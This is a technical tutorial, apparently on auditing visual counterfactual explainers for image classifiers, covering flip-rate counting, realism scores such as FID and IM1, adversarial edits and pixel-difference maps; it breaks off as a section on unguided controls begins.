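# How to audit visual counterfactual explainers for the changes they make to images

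## What a visual counterfactual explainer does and why its edits need checking

A visual counterfactual explainer is a program that edits a photograph until an image classifier changes its decision, then presents the edited photograph as an explanation of the original decision. It is a tool of explainable artificial intelligence, the branch of machine learning that tries to make neural networks' decisions understandable to people. Saliency maps, a better-known tool in the field, highlight the pixels that most influenced a decision but don't show what change to the image would have altered it. Developers use counterfactuals to check whether a classifier has learned the feature they intended or a shortcut in the training data.

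Suppose a classifier sorts portraits into "smiling" and "not smiling", and it labels one portrait "smiling". The explainer returns a second portrait, apparently of the same person, that the classifier labels "not smiling". In the second portrait, the mouth has closed, the hair falls differently, and the wall behind the head has lost some of its texture. Most viewers will assume the mouth explains the decision because they know what a smile is, but they can't tell from that which difference changed the classifier's output.

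The hair could have changed for two different reasons, and the picture alone does not show which one applies. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, warn that the image generator inside an explainer may accidentally alter a hairstyle when the target is the smile. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, describe a classifier that detects a smile whenever the hair is brown. For that classifier, a change of hair colour is the correct explanation.

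We write f for the classifier, x for the original image and x′ for the counterfactual image. The edit is every difference between x and x′, intended or not. A flip is a change in the classifier's decision. An attribute is a nameable property of an image, such as smiling or hair colour.

### The search behind the edit

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the task as a constrained minimisation. With y′ for the target class and M for the data manifold, it reads:

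minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to f(x′) = y′ and x′ ∈ M

The distance d grows as x′ differs more from x. Simple versions add up pixel differences, either as absolute values (ℓ1), which favours changing a few pixels, or as squares (ℓ2), which penalises many faint changes only lightly. Perceptual distances such as LPIPS compare a pretrained neural network's internal activations for the two images, so texture and structure count more than exact pixel values.

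The condition f(x′) = y′ requires a flip, meaning that x′ must be on the other side of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. The flip rate is the share of attempts that meet this condition.

The data manifold M is the set of plausible images, a very small part of all possible pixel combinations. Without the requirement that the edited image stay in M, the smallest edit that changes the classifier's prediction is usually an adversarial example, a faint pattern of noise that shows a person nothing meaningful.

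An exact solution would contain no removable passenger change, that is, no part of the edit that the flip did not need. Suppose the hair in x′ differs from the hair in x, and the classifier's decision still flips when the original hair is restored. The restored image is closer to x than x′ is. If it also looks like a plausible photograph, it satisfies every condition, so x′ was not the minimum.

Explainers do not find exact minima, and most do not even solve this problem. They solve a softer one, which Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, trace to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's work of 2017:

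minimise λ₁ · L(f(x′), y′) + λ₂ · d(x′, x)

Here the loss L measures how far the classifier's output is from the target. The designer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which set the trade-off between flipping the classifier and staying close to the original image. Neither goal is guaranteed. DiME, a widely used explainer, tries three successive values of λ₁ (8, 10 and 15) and records a failure if none of them flips the classifier, so two of its images may have been made with different values of λ₁.

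Nobody can write M down either. In practice, a generator, which is a model trained to produce realistic images, stands in for it, and "x′ lies on the data manifold" becomes "this generator can produce x′". One recent method, from *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026), does compute an exact probability density for each candidate, using an invertible network called a normalizing flow. The paper's results on faces cast doubt on density as a measure of plausibility. An older method, REVISE, reached a higher log density (−1909 against −1951), but its images were much farther from the originals (an LPIPS distance of 0.952 against 0.21).

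The distance term can also favor a less informative edit. Bender and colleagues imagine a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest edit that flips the classifier may be a faint scatter of unrelated pixels, but a person would learn more from a clear change to the mouth.

### How the main families make their edits

The earliest methods did not use a generator. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) explained why a network labelled a bird a crested auklet rather than a red-faced cormorant by substituting features from a real photograph of a cormorant. The network's early layers turn each photograph into a grid of feature cells. The method tries replacing each auklet cell with each cormorant cell, keeps the swap that most raises the score for "cormorant", and repeats until the network labels the bird a cormorant. It then marks the swapped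 region in each photograph, in this example the two beaks. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues) later required both regions to contain the same part of the object, so a beak can only replace a beak.

Goyal and colleagues called their method faithful by design because every swap comes directly from the classifier's own features. They doubted that explanations produced by a separately trained model would be faithful. Almost every later family of explainers relies on such a model, and a medical-imaging paper from September 2026 still objects that this uses one black box to explain another.

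The next methods searched in latent space. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers that give its position in a latent space, and a decoder turns the list back into an image. DiVE, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues, looks for a small shift ε of the original's position z such that the decoded image D(z + ε) gets the target answer. Each latent coordinate is meant to control one attribute, so that shifting few coordinates changes few attributes. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which trained a generative adversarial network for the same purpose, described how this fails when the same coordinate has different effects on different images. It might dilate a cat's pupils in one image and shorten its ears in another.

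DiVE's designers considered "remove the smile" a trivial explanation of a smile classifier, so some versions of DiVE hold fixed the latent directions that most influence the classifier and search among the rest. This is a sensible way to look for spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the label that hold in the training data but not in the task itself. Because of this restriction, however, a change of hair in a DiVE image is no evidence that hair is the classifier's main cue.

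Since 2022, most visual counterfactual explainers have used diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it can edit a photograph by adding noise and then removing it along a slightly different path. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduces DiME, which shifts each denoising step along the classifier's gradient, the direction that moves the classifier's output fastest towards the target. Because the classifier was trained only on clean images, DiME has to generate a clean image at every step to compute that gradient, which makes it slow.

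ACE, by the same three researchers a year later, reverses the order. It runs an adversarial attack on the photograph, but passes each candidate through a short cycle of noising and denoising before the classifier receives it, so that fine noise alone cannot change the classifier's output. It then marks the regions that changed most and restores the original everywhere else.

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) presented DVCE, which uses a second classifier hardened against adversarial attack. The guiding direction comes from this second classifier and is rotated, where necessary, to within 30 degrees of the explained classifier's gradient. At 30 degrees, the component of each push perpendicular to that gradient is half as long as the push itself (the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5). Farid and colleagues found that the second classifier did confound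 DVCE's images.

These methods now serve mostly as baselines. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) describes a rapid shift towards diffusion and flow matching, a related technique in which a network learns a velocity that carries noise to images. Its method edits the internal representation of a large pretrained vision model and generates the resulting image with a diffusion decoder. *MaskDiME* (2026) keeps the DiME scheme and adds masks that confine the edit. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model through a layer of named concepts that a user can switch on and off. *Text to Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, 2024) had already adapted a text-to-image generator for the harder case in which an auditor can see the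 classifier's predictions but not its gradients.

Two methods from the Technical University of Denmark show how fast explainers were in the second half of 2026. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow model that predicts a clean image in one step, and needs 6.4 minutes for 1,000 small face images. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) runs flow matching in a latent space and reports a 58-fold speed-up over DiME. Speed matters to an auditor because most audit checks consist of rerunning the explainer under altered conditions.

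### Four origins of a change

Each difference between x and x′ has a history, and there are four to consider. They often occur together in one image.

**The classifier responds to it.** Every explainer is supposed to make changes for this reason, but the result need not look sensible. Bender and colleagues give the example of a blond-hair classifier that switches to "non-blond" when the hair darkens, and also when the person gains a beard. If most men in the training photographs had dark hair, the added beard accurately reflects what the classifier learned, even though it looks like a generator error. An auditor can check this by undoing or applying only that change and running the classifier again, as covered in the section on which part of the edit caused the decision to change.

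**The generator could not reproduce the original exactly.** An image that passes through an autoencoder comes back slightly different even when no edit is requested. In *CLEAR*, Zeng and colleagues give this as one of two reasons latent-space explainers had been less faithful than those that work on pixels. Added noise increases the difference. Their method starts from a mixture of 0.6 parts image code and 0.4 parts random noise, and the generator has to fill in whatever the noise covers. The lost wall texture in the smile example would be a typical result. To detect such changes, the auditor runs an unguided control, which is the same generative process with the classifier's signal switched off, and measures which pixels still change.

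Recent explainers suppress such changes by pasting the original pixels back outside a mask. This works, but it can also remove changes to regions the classifier relies on. *CLEAR* builds its mask from a saliency map of the classifier. For the smile task, it keeps the top 5 per cent of pixels, then only the largest connected patch of those, slightly widened. *FiRe* builds its mask in much the same way. If a classifier relied on both the mouth and a separate patch of hair, the final image could normally show a change to only one of them. A masked explainer's edits are therefore local partly because of the mask, and the lack of changes elsewhere is weak evidence that the classifier ignores those regions.

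**The generator's training data ties the edited attribute to another.** In an example from Bender and Morik, a generator asked for darker hair may also darken the eyebrows, because the two vary together in its training photographs. Most of this research uses CelebA, a collection of some 200,000 celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels each, in which blond hair tends to appear with heavy make-up and rarely on men. Augustin and colleagues raise a related concern about generators that take class labels as input. Such a generator adds what it learned about the class in its own training, but all information about the class should come from the classifier under study.

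An unguided control may well miss these changes, since they appear only when an edit is steered toward changing the hair. Counting attributes before and after the edit can reveal them, but this requires an attribute predictor, a separate model that identifies the attributes in an image. Papers often call it an oracle, though it makes errors and may have learned the same correlations as the generator. In the DiME paper, Jeanneret and colleagues challenge this use of CelebA, arguing that the assumption of unentangled attributes can be largely wrong. In *Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Velazquez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) add that CelebA's labels do not fully describe its images. They built synthetic images whose labels do, which allow a cleaner test than any collection of portraits.

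**An edit can be adversarial**, meaning that it flips the classifier through a local quirk and means nothing to a person. Farid and colleagues searched an autoencoder's latent space by following the classifier's gradient and got only imperceptible changes. Augustin and colleagues saw hardly any visible change when they guided a diffusion process with an ordinary classifier, one not hardened against adversarial changes. Bender and colleagues argue that keeping edits on the data manifold is not a full defence, because such quirks exist along the manifold too. Bender and Morik count a flip only if the edit also flips a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first, because a quirk of one set of weights should not carry over to another. The section on the decision boundary covers this kind of test.

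Defences against adversarial changes use another model to filter the classifier's signals. DVCE uses the hardened classifier for this. Farid and colleagues compare the classifier's gradient, patch by patch, with what their diffusion model associates with the target class, and discard the patches where the two differ. *CLEAR* weakens the part of the gradient that opposes the generator's direction. These filters remove noise, but they could also remove signals of the real, unusual classifier behaviour that many audits set out to find, such as reliance on a background that the generator does not connect with the class.

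### Three questions to keep apart

An audit covers what changed in the image, what changed the classifier's output, and what a person concludes from the edit. Each requires a different measurement, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others.

An auditor finds what changed by comparing x with x′, in pixels and in attributes, without using the classifier. In the smile example, this comparison would list the mouth, the hair and the wall, with some measure of how much each differs.

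The only way to find out which changes moved the classifier is to run f on more images, such as the original with only the mouth altered, or the counterfactual with its original hair restored. Looking at the edited hair isn't enough, because hair that the classifier responds to can have exactly the same pixels as hair that merely follows from the generator's training data.

What a person concludes depends on the viewer as well as the image. Someone who sees the closed mouth and decides that the classifier looks at mouths could be wrong, even if the first two answers have been recorded. Velazquez and colleagues argue that common metrics do not accurately reflect how useful an explanation is to its users. Studies with people can come closer to measuring that usefulness. Goyal and colleagues found that volunteers learned to tell bird species apart better when they saw counterfactual explanations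 along with the training examples. That result is about learning birds, though, and does not show whether the volunteers understood the network any better.

We can't judge any of this from how realistic x′ looks, because assessing realism involves neither comparing x′ with x nor running f again. A realistic portrait may differ from the original in ten ways when the classifier needed only one of them to change its prediction. Augustin and colleagues saw earlier methods produce realistic images with so little in common with the original that they gave little insight.

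Published scores show the same gap. In *CLEAR*, Zeng and colleagues compare methods on smiling faces. Their own method has the best of eleven realism scores (an FID of 2.18, where lower is better), while an older latent diffusion method, the text-guided version of Farid and colleagues' explainer, scores 13.6. But the older method does better, at 1.68 against 2.28, on a separate score for how far the edits depart from the way facial attributes naturally vary together, where lower is also better. Bender and colleagues argue that a poor-quality image that correctly exposes the features a classifier uses is worth more than a beautiful one that does not. If a classifier relies on the background, for example, a useful counterfactual changes the background, even if the result looks odd.

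## Counting failures and scoring realism before looking at the edits

Published examples are a poor guide to how often an explainer works, because researchers choose which ones to publish. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) shows some hand-picked successes above a row of edits too weak to change the classifier's prediction and a row of nonsensical images. It recommends evaluating every image, including failures. An audit therefore begins by counting how often the explainer fails. Before running the explainer, the auditor fixes the classifier, the images, the target classes and the time limit.

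### Fixing the terms of the count

"The classifier" here means one set of weights together with its pixel scaling and its software. *Does Target Class Matter?* (Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) shows why this definition is needed. The study compared explainers written for two software libraries, Keras and PyTorch, and trained most of its networks once in each. Two of the resulting pairs differed in test accuracy by 4.3 and 5.3 percentage points, so some explainers were tested on a slightly different classifier from the others. For one network, the study instead copied a single set of weights into both libraries. One explainer, alibi-CF, failed on almost every attempt with this network, which happened with no other network.

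The images can be a random sample or a complete validation set, as long as nobody replaces the difficult ones later. The starting class should be the one f assigns, which differs from the true label when the image is misclassified. The time limit, in seconds or search steps, has to include retries, so trying DiME's three successive values of λ₁ counts as one attempt.

Every attempt then ends in one of four ways. The edited image reaches the target class, lands in some third class, or stays in the original class, or else the search hits the limit without an answer. With N attempts in all,

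flip rate = (number of attempts with f(x′) = y′) / N

and the timeouts stay in N.

When a classifier has more than two classes, an edited image can leave its original class without reaching the target class. A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, separates untargeted counterfactuals, which only have to leave the original class, from targeted ones, which have to reach a chosen class. Published definitions sometimes blur the two. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) describes "target-class validity" as the share of images that reach the target, but its printed formula counts any change of class. The two measures can differ widely. When Väth and colleagues explained SimCLR, a network that learned its features without labels, about 45 per cent of the edited images reached the target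 class, almost none stayed in the original one, and the rest moved to other classes.

### What a single target class hides

Kareem and colleagues tested five explainers on nine network architectures, six for MNIST (handwritten digits) and three for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), using 100 images for each possible target class.

Of the five, alibi-CF is closest to the scheme of Wachter and colleagues and changes pixels directly, without a generator. Min-Edit and C-Min-Edit search the latent space of a generative adversarial network, and C-Min-Edit adds a penalty for distance from the original. PIECE uses the same generator, but first identifies features of the original that would be unusual in the target class, then moves them towards more typical values. The last, alibi-Proto-CF, pulls the image towards a prototype, an average of target-class examples in an autoencoder's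 latent space.

In the table, "all targets" is the percentage of image-and-target pairs that flipped as intended, with timeouts counted as failures. "At least one" is the percentage of images for which the explainer reached one or more of the nine possible targets.

| Explainer | All targets, MNIST | All targets, CIFAR-10 | At least one, MNIST | At least one, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 68.65 | 99.30 | 98.82 | 100.00 |
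| alibi-Proto-CF | 67.21 | 65.78 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Min-Edit | 61.69 | 98.48 | 97.64 | 100.00 |
| alibi-CF | 60.55 | 91.74 | 76.60 | 100.00 |
| PIECE | 27.22 | 75.48 | 78.79 | 99.00 |

On MNIST, PIECE reached an average of between two and three of the nine targets per image. Its success rate is less than half of alibi-CF's when all targets count, but slightly higher when reaching one target is enough. On CIFAR-10, alibi-Proto-CF has the lowest success rate over all targets, missing a third of the transitions, but it reached at least one target for every image. An evaluator who counted only each image's easiest target would therefore give it a perfect score.

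Testing only one pair of classes can distort the result just as badly. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57 per cent of attempts, but a 7 into a 6 in only 9 per cent. The reverse change, from 9 to 4, worked 33 per cent of the time. Testing PIECE only on changing 4s into 9s would have doubled its apparent flip rate.

Larger images show the same dependence. Väth and colleagues used ImageNet, which contains photographs in a thousand classes. With the Swin classifier, 90 per cent of attempts succeeded between closely related classes, such as cheetah and leopard, but the rate fell by 35 percentage points when the targets were less related. Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu (2025), in *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*, found that the number of classes may also matter. One explainer they tested, CounteRGAN, turned ones into eights in 15 per cent of cases when the classifier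 knew only those two digits, and turned five other digits into eights in 47 per cent of cases with a ten-digit classifier. Another, REVISE, succeeded in 100 per cent of cases in both settings. The starting digits also differed between the settings, so CounteRGAN's results can't be attributed to the number of classes alone.

An audit should record timeouts separately. Kareem and colleagues argue that an explainer that times out has not given a wrong answer and might have found a right one with more time. That is fair to the method, but dropping timeouts from the denominator raises PIECE's success rate for turning a 4 into a 9 from 57 to 78 per cent. PIECE's average run time on MNIST was 2.7 times as long across all attempts as across successful ones alone.

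Even without timeouts, PIECE's success rates stayed well below 100 per cent. Kareem and colleagues suspect that the settings restrict the search too much, since the quantity that PIECE, Min-Edit and C-Min-Edit were supposed to minimise sometimes kept rising. They also blame bugs in the original code. A longer time limit or repaired code might close a gap in the results, so until those fixes have been tried, the gap is not evidence about the classifier.

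### How the realism scores work

An explainer can flip every image by filling it with noise, so auditors usually add a score for realism. The most common is the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, which compares two sets of images, here the originals and the counterfactuals. A pretrained network, Inception V3, turns each image into a list of numbers. With μ₁ and μ₂ for the average lists of the two sets, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ for their covariance matrices (which record how the numbers vary together),

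FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂) − 2 tr(√(Σ₁Σ₂))

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better. An explainer that handed back every original untouched would score exactly 0, the best value possible, because the two sets would be identical.

The split version, sFID, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie used to evaluate ACE, removes part of this advantage. It compares counterfactuals made from one half of the images with the originals in the other half, and averages the result over several random splits. An explainer that leaves images unchanged no longer scores 0, but it still scores as well as real photographs.

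FID also tends to grow with the size of the edit. *[Re] Explaining in Style*, a replication of the 2021 method that edits faces and cats attribute by attribute, found higher FID scores when the counterfactual changed more attributes. Scores are also hard to compare between papers. Väth and colleagues used 64-dimensional Inception features and got values around 1, while Hvilshøj and colleagues used 256-dimensional features from a different network and got values between 98 and 484 on faces.

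IM1 and IM2 come from Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, who also devised the method behind alibi-Proto-CF. Both scores use autoencoders as a test of class membership, on the idea that an autoencoder reproduces well only the kind of image it has seen. Write AE_y for an autoencoder trained on the original class, AE_y′ for one trained on the target class, AE for one trained on all classes, and ε for a small constant that prevents division by zero. Then

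IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_y′(x′)‖₂² / (‖x′ − AE_y(x′)‖₂² + ε)

IM2 = ‖AE_y′(x′) − AE(x′)‖₂² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

Lower is better for both IM1 and IM2. An IM1 above 1 means the original class's autoencoder reproduces the edited image better than the target class's does. In one of the paper's examples, an edit that was supposed to turn a 5 into a 3 still looked like a 5 and had an IM1 of 1.81. Another edit turned a 5 into a recognisable 6 and had an IM1 of 1.04. Their IM2 values were much closer, at 0.15 and 0.12.

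A more direct approach measures how far the edited image is from real examples of the target class. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, define implausibility as

impl(x′) = (1 / |X_y′|) · Σ dist(x′, x), summed over all x in X_y′

where X_y′ is a sample of training images from the target class. They average over the sample because a single nearest neighbour might be an outlier. For images, dist is structural dissimilarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and again lower is better. There is some psychological support for looking at typical examples. In the user studies of *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), people who edited images by hand did not look for the smallest change. They made larger edits that brought the image nearer to a prototype of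 the other class.

Kareem and colleagues add a statistic from geography, Moran's I, which measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar values and needs no second model. For an image with n pixels of value xᵢ and mean x̄,

I = (n / W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixels i and j touch, including diagonally, and 0 otherwise. W is the sum of all the weights. Values of the statistic near 1 mean smooth regions, and values near 0 mean randomness.

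A 4 × 4 checkerboard of zeros and ones has 24 pairs of pixels that share a side, all with opposite values, and 18 diagonal pairs, all with equal values. Each pair counts in both directions, so W is 84. The mean is 0.5 and every deviation is ±0.5, so the double sum is 2 × (18 − 24) × 0.25 = −3. The squared deviations add up to 4, so I = (16/84) × (−3/4), or about −0.14. A grid of the same size with a black left half and a white right half scores 0.52. Kareem and colleagues illustrate the value −1 with a perfectly alternating pattern, but their weights can't produce that value on a checkerboard because the diagonal neighbours match. With only the four side neighbours, the score would be exactly −1.

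The statistic works as a detector of one particular fault. In an example where the explainers had to turn a 7 into a 3, alibi-Proto-CF left a checkerboard pattern in a corner, and its image scored 0.451, compared with 0.723 for the original and at least 0.685 for the other explainers shown in the figure. However, a blurred image would pass easily, and so would a smooth image that is completely wrong. Kareem and colleagues also tried the difference in Moran's I between x and x′, but this version favours tiny edits because they hardly change Moran's I.

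### How little the scores agree

Kareem and colleagues compared the scores using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the images in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and 0 when there is no consistent relation. The correlation between IM1 and implausibility was 0.014 on MNIST and −0.066 on CIFAR-10. The correlation between Moran's I and implausibility was 0.262 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10.

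The signs depend on whether a high implausibility score is good or bad, and the paper is confusing on this point. High values are bad in the formula it takes from Altmeyer and colleagues, but its results table marks them as good. Some averages on CIFAR-10 are slightly negative (−0.006 for alibi-CF and −0.007 for alibi-Proto-CF), which is possible for structural similarity but not for a distance. Most likely the column holds average similarity to the target class, mislabeled as implausibility.

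On that reading, if two scores agreed, the correlation would be strongly negative with IM1 and strongly positive with Moran's I. The correlations with IM1 are practically zero, with the wrong sign on MNIST, and those with Moran's I have the right sign but are weak. Even that weak agreement may come from one explainer, because the images from alibi-Proto-CF formed a separate cluster and Kareem and colleagues saw no similar pattern in the other explainers. Statistical significance tells us almost nothing about the strength of these correlations, since with 22,877 images even a correlation of 0.014 has a p-value of 0.037.

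An explainer can rank first on one score and last on another. On MNIST, alibi-Proto-CF has the best IM1 of the five explainers, at 1.08, and the worst Moran's I, at 0.50. It also has the lowest average similarity to the target class, at 0.14, compared with 0.57 for PIECE. The score it does best on, IM1, is the one its designers introduced alongside the method.

Kareem and colleagues also warn that the high flip rates on CIFAR-10 do not mean better explanations, because plausibility was considerably lower there. In their table, only the implausibility metric supports this. IM1 was better on CIFAR-10 for every explainer, and Moran's I was better for four of the five. I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from differences in either direction, since photographs are smoother than pen strokes even before editing and the autoencoders differ between datasets.

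### Whether the scores catch adversarial changes

In 2021, Hvilshøj and colleagues asked whether such scores separate good counterfactuals from tiny adversarial changes. They compared a gradient method that makes faint pixel edits, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, and their own generative method, whose edits were larger and looked more realistic to the human eye.

On CelebA-HQ portraits, with make-up as the attribute to change, the IM1 scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 1.03 in that order, which slightly favours the faint edits. FID did better, at 206, 484 and 98. On MNIST, however, the gradient method had a better FID than the generative one (50 against 91), although its digits were harder to recognise. The researchers acknowledge that part of these differences may come from the classifiers, because the generative method explained its own invertible network while the other two explained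 an ordinary one.

An almost entirely black image got a better IM2 score than a readable 8. The same counterfactuals also got an IM2 about three to nine times as high when the researchers scaled pixel values from 0 to 1 instead of −0.5 to 0.5 and trained new autoencoders to match. Comparing IM2 scores across papers that scale pixels differently could therefore lead a reader to pick the wrong method.

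They proposed two replacements, both based on other classifiers that should not share f's quirks. The oracle score is the share of counterfactual images to which a second classifier assigns the same class as f. The Label Variation Score needs a dataset with several labels for each image. For a label l, an attribute predictor o_l gives a probability for each answer, and the score averages how much those probabilities differ before and after the edit:

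LVS_l = average over all x of JS( o_l(x), o_l(x′) )

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The score should be high for the label the edit targets and low for unrelated labels. For example, a make-up edit may reasonably change "lipstick" but should not change "smiling".

The oracle score only partly fixed the problem. On the portraits, the gradient method scored 83 per cent and the generative method 90, a small difference given that the first made faint edits and the second made visible ones. On MNIST, the gradient method's images scored 73 per cent with one pixel scaling and 48 per cent with the other, because each scaling required a newly trained oracle.

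Väth and colleagues generated 92,400 edited images, using seven classifiers and four versions of a diffusion explainer. They settled on four measures: the flip rate, the share of images that other classifiers assign to the target class, LPIPS for closeness, and FID for realism. They dropped pixel distances because these match human perception poorly, and the oracle score because two classifiers can agree on a class that is not the target.

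The most useful control was a network with random weights. The explainer never flipped it to the target class, yet its images had an FID of 1.18 and an LPIPS of 0.26, the lowest LPIPS of all seven classifiers. Images for the one classifier hardened against adversarial attack scored worse on both, with an FID of 1.87 and an LPIPS of 0.38, but the explainer flipped that classifier 84 per cent of the time. Other classifiers placed 66 to 76 per cent of those images in the target class, far more than for images made for most of the other networks. Anyone who compared only realism and closeness would have preferred the untrained network's explanations.

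The explainer also changed the random network's images. Other trained classifiers assigned 14 to 23 per cent of them to the target class, because the explainer took the direction of its edits from a second, robust classifier, as DVCE does. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every image that the classifier under study does not place in the target class. An auditor can follow that rule, as long as the discarded images still count as failures.

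A high flip rate can mislead. When Väth and colleagues removed the hardened classifier's guidance, the flip rate for AlexNet, an older image network, fell only from 99 to 98 per cent. But the share of its edited images that another network assigned to the target class fell from 43 to about 6 per cent.

Later work, including Bender and Morik's, has kept the idea of a second classifier, and FID is still in use. Kareem and colleagues still report IM1 and IM2, though they repeat earlier doubts about IM2. They conclude that no single plausibility score is enough and that people may have to judge the images.

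In an audit, realism scores are most useful as a filter. The auditor can first compute them on real images of the target class, then check for artefacts in the counterfactuals that score far outside that range. A low flip rate is more serious than a few odd-looking images, because findings and scores based only on successful flips apply only to the images the explainer could flip.

An explainer that flips most of its images within the time limit, without obvious damage to them, has produced edits worth inspecting, but these checks don't show why the classifier flipped. For example, Altmeyer and colleagues used three explainers to turn the same 9 into a 7 for the same simple classifier, which gave each result a very high probability of being a 7. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third, from REVISE, was a convincing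 7 whose shape came partly from REVISE's own generator.

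## Measuring which pixels changed

A difference map shows how much the counterfactual image x′ differs from the original x at each pixel. Computing it takes a single subtraction, but the auditor's choices before and after that subtraction greatly affect what the map shows.

### From two images to a difference map

The auditor first aligns the two images. Explainers often crop or resize a photograph before editing it, so the original has to go through the same steps. Even a one-pixel misalignment makes every outline in the photograph look like a change.

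With pixel values from 0 to 255, the signed difference at pixel p in colour channel c is

δ(p, c) = x′(p, c) − x(p, c)

The sign is worth keeping because an absolute difference would show that the hair changed, but not whether it became darker or lighter. A threshold τ then separates changed pixels from unchanged ones:

p counts as changed if max over c of |δ(p, c)| > τ

The threshold τ has to be higher than the pixel differences that file formats introduce. The auditor can measure these by saving the original image in the explainer's output format, reloading it and subtracting the result from the original. Any one value of τ is still partly arbitrary, so it helps to report results at two or three values.

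The report should give the fraction of pixels that changed, the average and largest size of the change (|δ|) among those pixels, and the position of each connected patch of changed pixels. If an expert has outlined the region that ought to matter, the auditor can also report the overlap, which is the number of changed pixels inside the outline divided by the number of pixels that are changed, inside the outline, or both.

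Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, measured this overlap for three chest X-ray classifiers. It was between 0.21 and 0.35 for an enlarged heart but at most 0.03 for a collapsed lung, even for the two classifiers that detected a collapsed lung reasonably well. The paper suggests that those two classifiers may use spurious features or a confounding condition, or that the experts' outlines may be wrong. One radiologist in the study suspected that the classifier was relying on the chest tube. A low overlap is therefore a reason to look more closely at the classifier, and doesn't by itself count against the explainer.

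Cohen and colleagues set their threshold so that each map marked as many pixels as the expert's outline contained. This makes overlaps comparable but fixes the marked area in advance. Similarly, a map that always marks the 5 per cent of pixels that changed most will mark 5 per cent of the image whether the edit is tiny or huge.

### What each distance misses

Papers often reduce the whole map to one number. The three usual pixel distances are

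L1 = Σ |δᵢ|

L2 = √( Σ δᵢ² )

L∞ = max |δᵢ|

where i runs over every pixel and channel. For illustration, take a grey image of 256 by 256 pixels and two possible edits. One adds 2 brightness levels to the entire image, and the other adds 128 levels to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels.

| Distance | Whole image, 2 levels | Small patch, 128 levels |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| L2 | 512 | 4,096 |
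| L∞ | 2 | 128 |

L1 can give the same score to a faint tint across the image and a small bright square. L2 would then score the square higher, but strong changes dominate it, so a faint change across a whole face may barely raise it. L∞ doesn't depend on area, so one white pixel gets the same score as a white wall. None of the three depends on how the changes are arranged, so scattering the same differences at random over the image would leave all three values unchanged.

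The choice of distance metric can reverse the ranking of two explainers. On ImageNet, Farid and colleagues measured an L1 distance of 5,038 for an older explainer, SVCE, and 6,453 for DVCE, so SVCE's edits were closer to the original images. By L2, DVCE's were slightly closer (24 against 25). The L1 distance for their own latent diffusion method was about twice SVCE's. They attribute this to fine detail that the decoder fills in, and warn that such detail confounds pixel distances.

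Blurring is a well-known problem for L2, since it visibly changes a photograph while moving each pixel value only a little. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 human judgements of similarity and found that the internal activations of trained networks matched them far better than earlier formulas did. This led to LPIPS, which *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) writes out as

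LPIPS = Σ over layers l of (1 / (H_l W_l)) · Σ over h, w of ‖ w_l ⊙ (F_l(h, w) − F′_l(h, w)) ‖₂²

Here F_l and F′_l are the normalised activations for the two images at layer l, which has height H_l and width W_l. The vector w_l holds a learned weight for each channel, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. *AEROBLADE* (2024), which uses LPIPS to detect generated images, takes activations from five layers of the VGG16 network.

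Because LPIPS averages over positions, a small edit in a large image adds little to the score, and the score doesn't show where the edit is. An auditor can locate the edit by keeping the value at each position. The human judgements behind LPIPS came from patches of 64 by 64 pixels, which Zhang and colleagues chose partly to focus on low-level similarity. I wouldn't rely on LPIPS to judge whether an edited face still looks like the same person.

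### Running the unguided control

A difference map includes every change the generator made, whatever the reason. The unguided control estimates how much of that change would have happened without the classifier.

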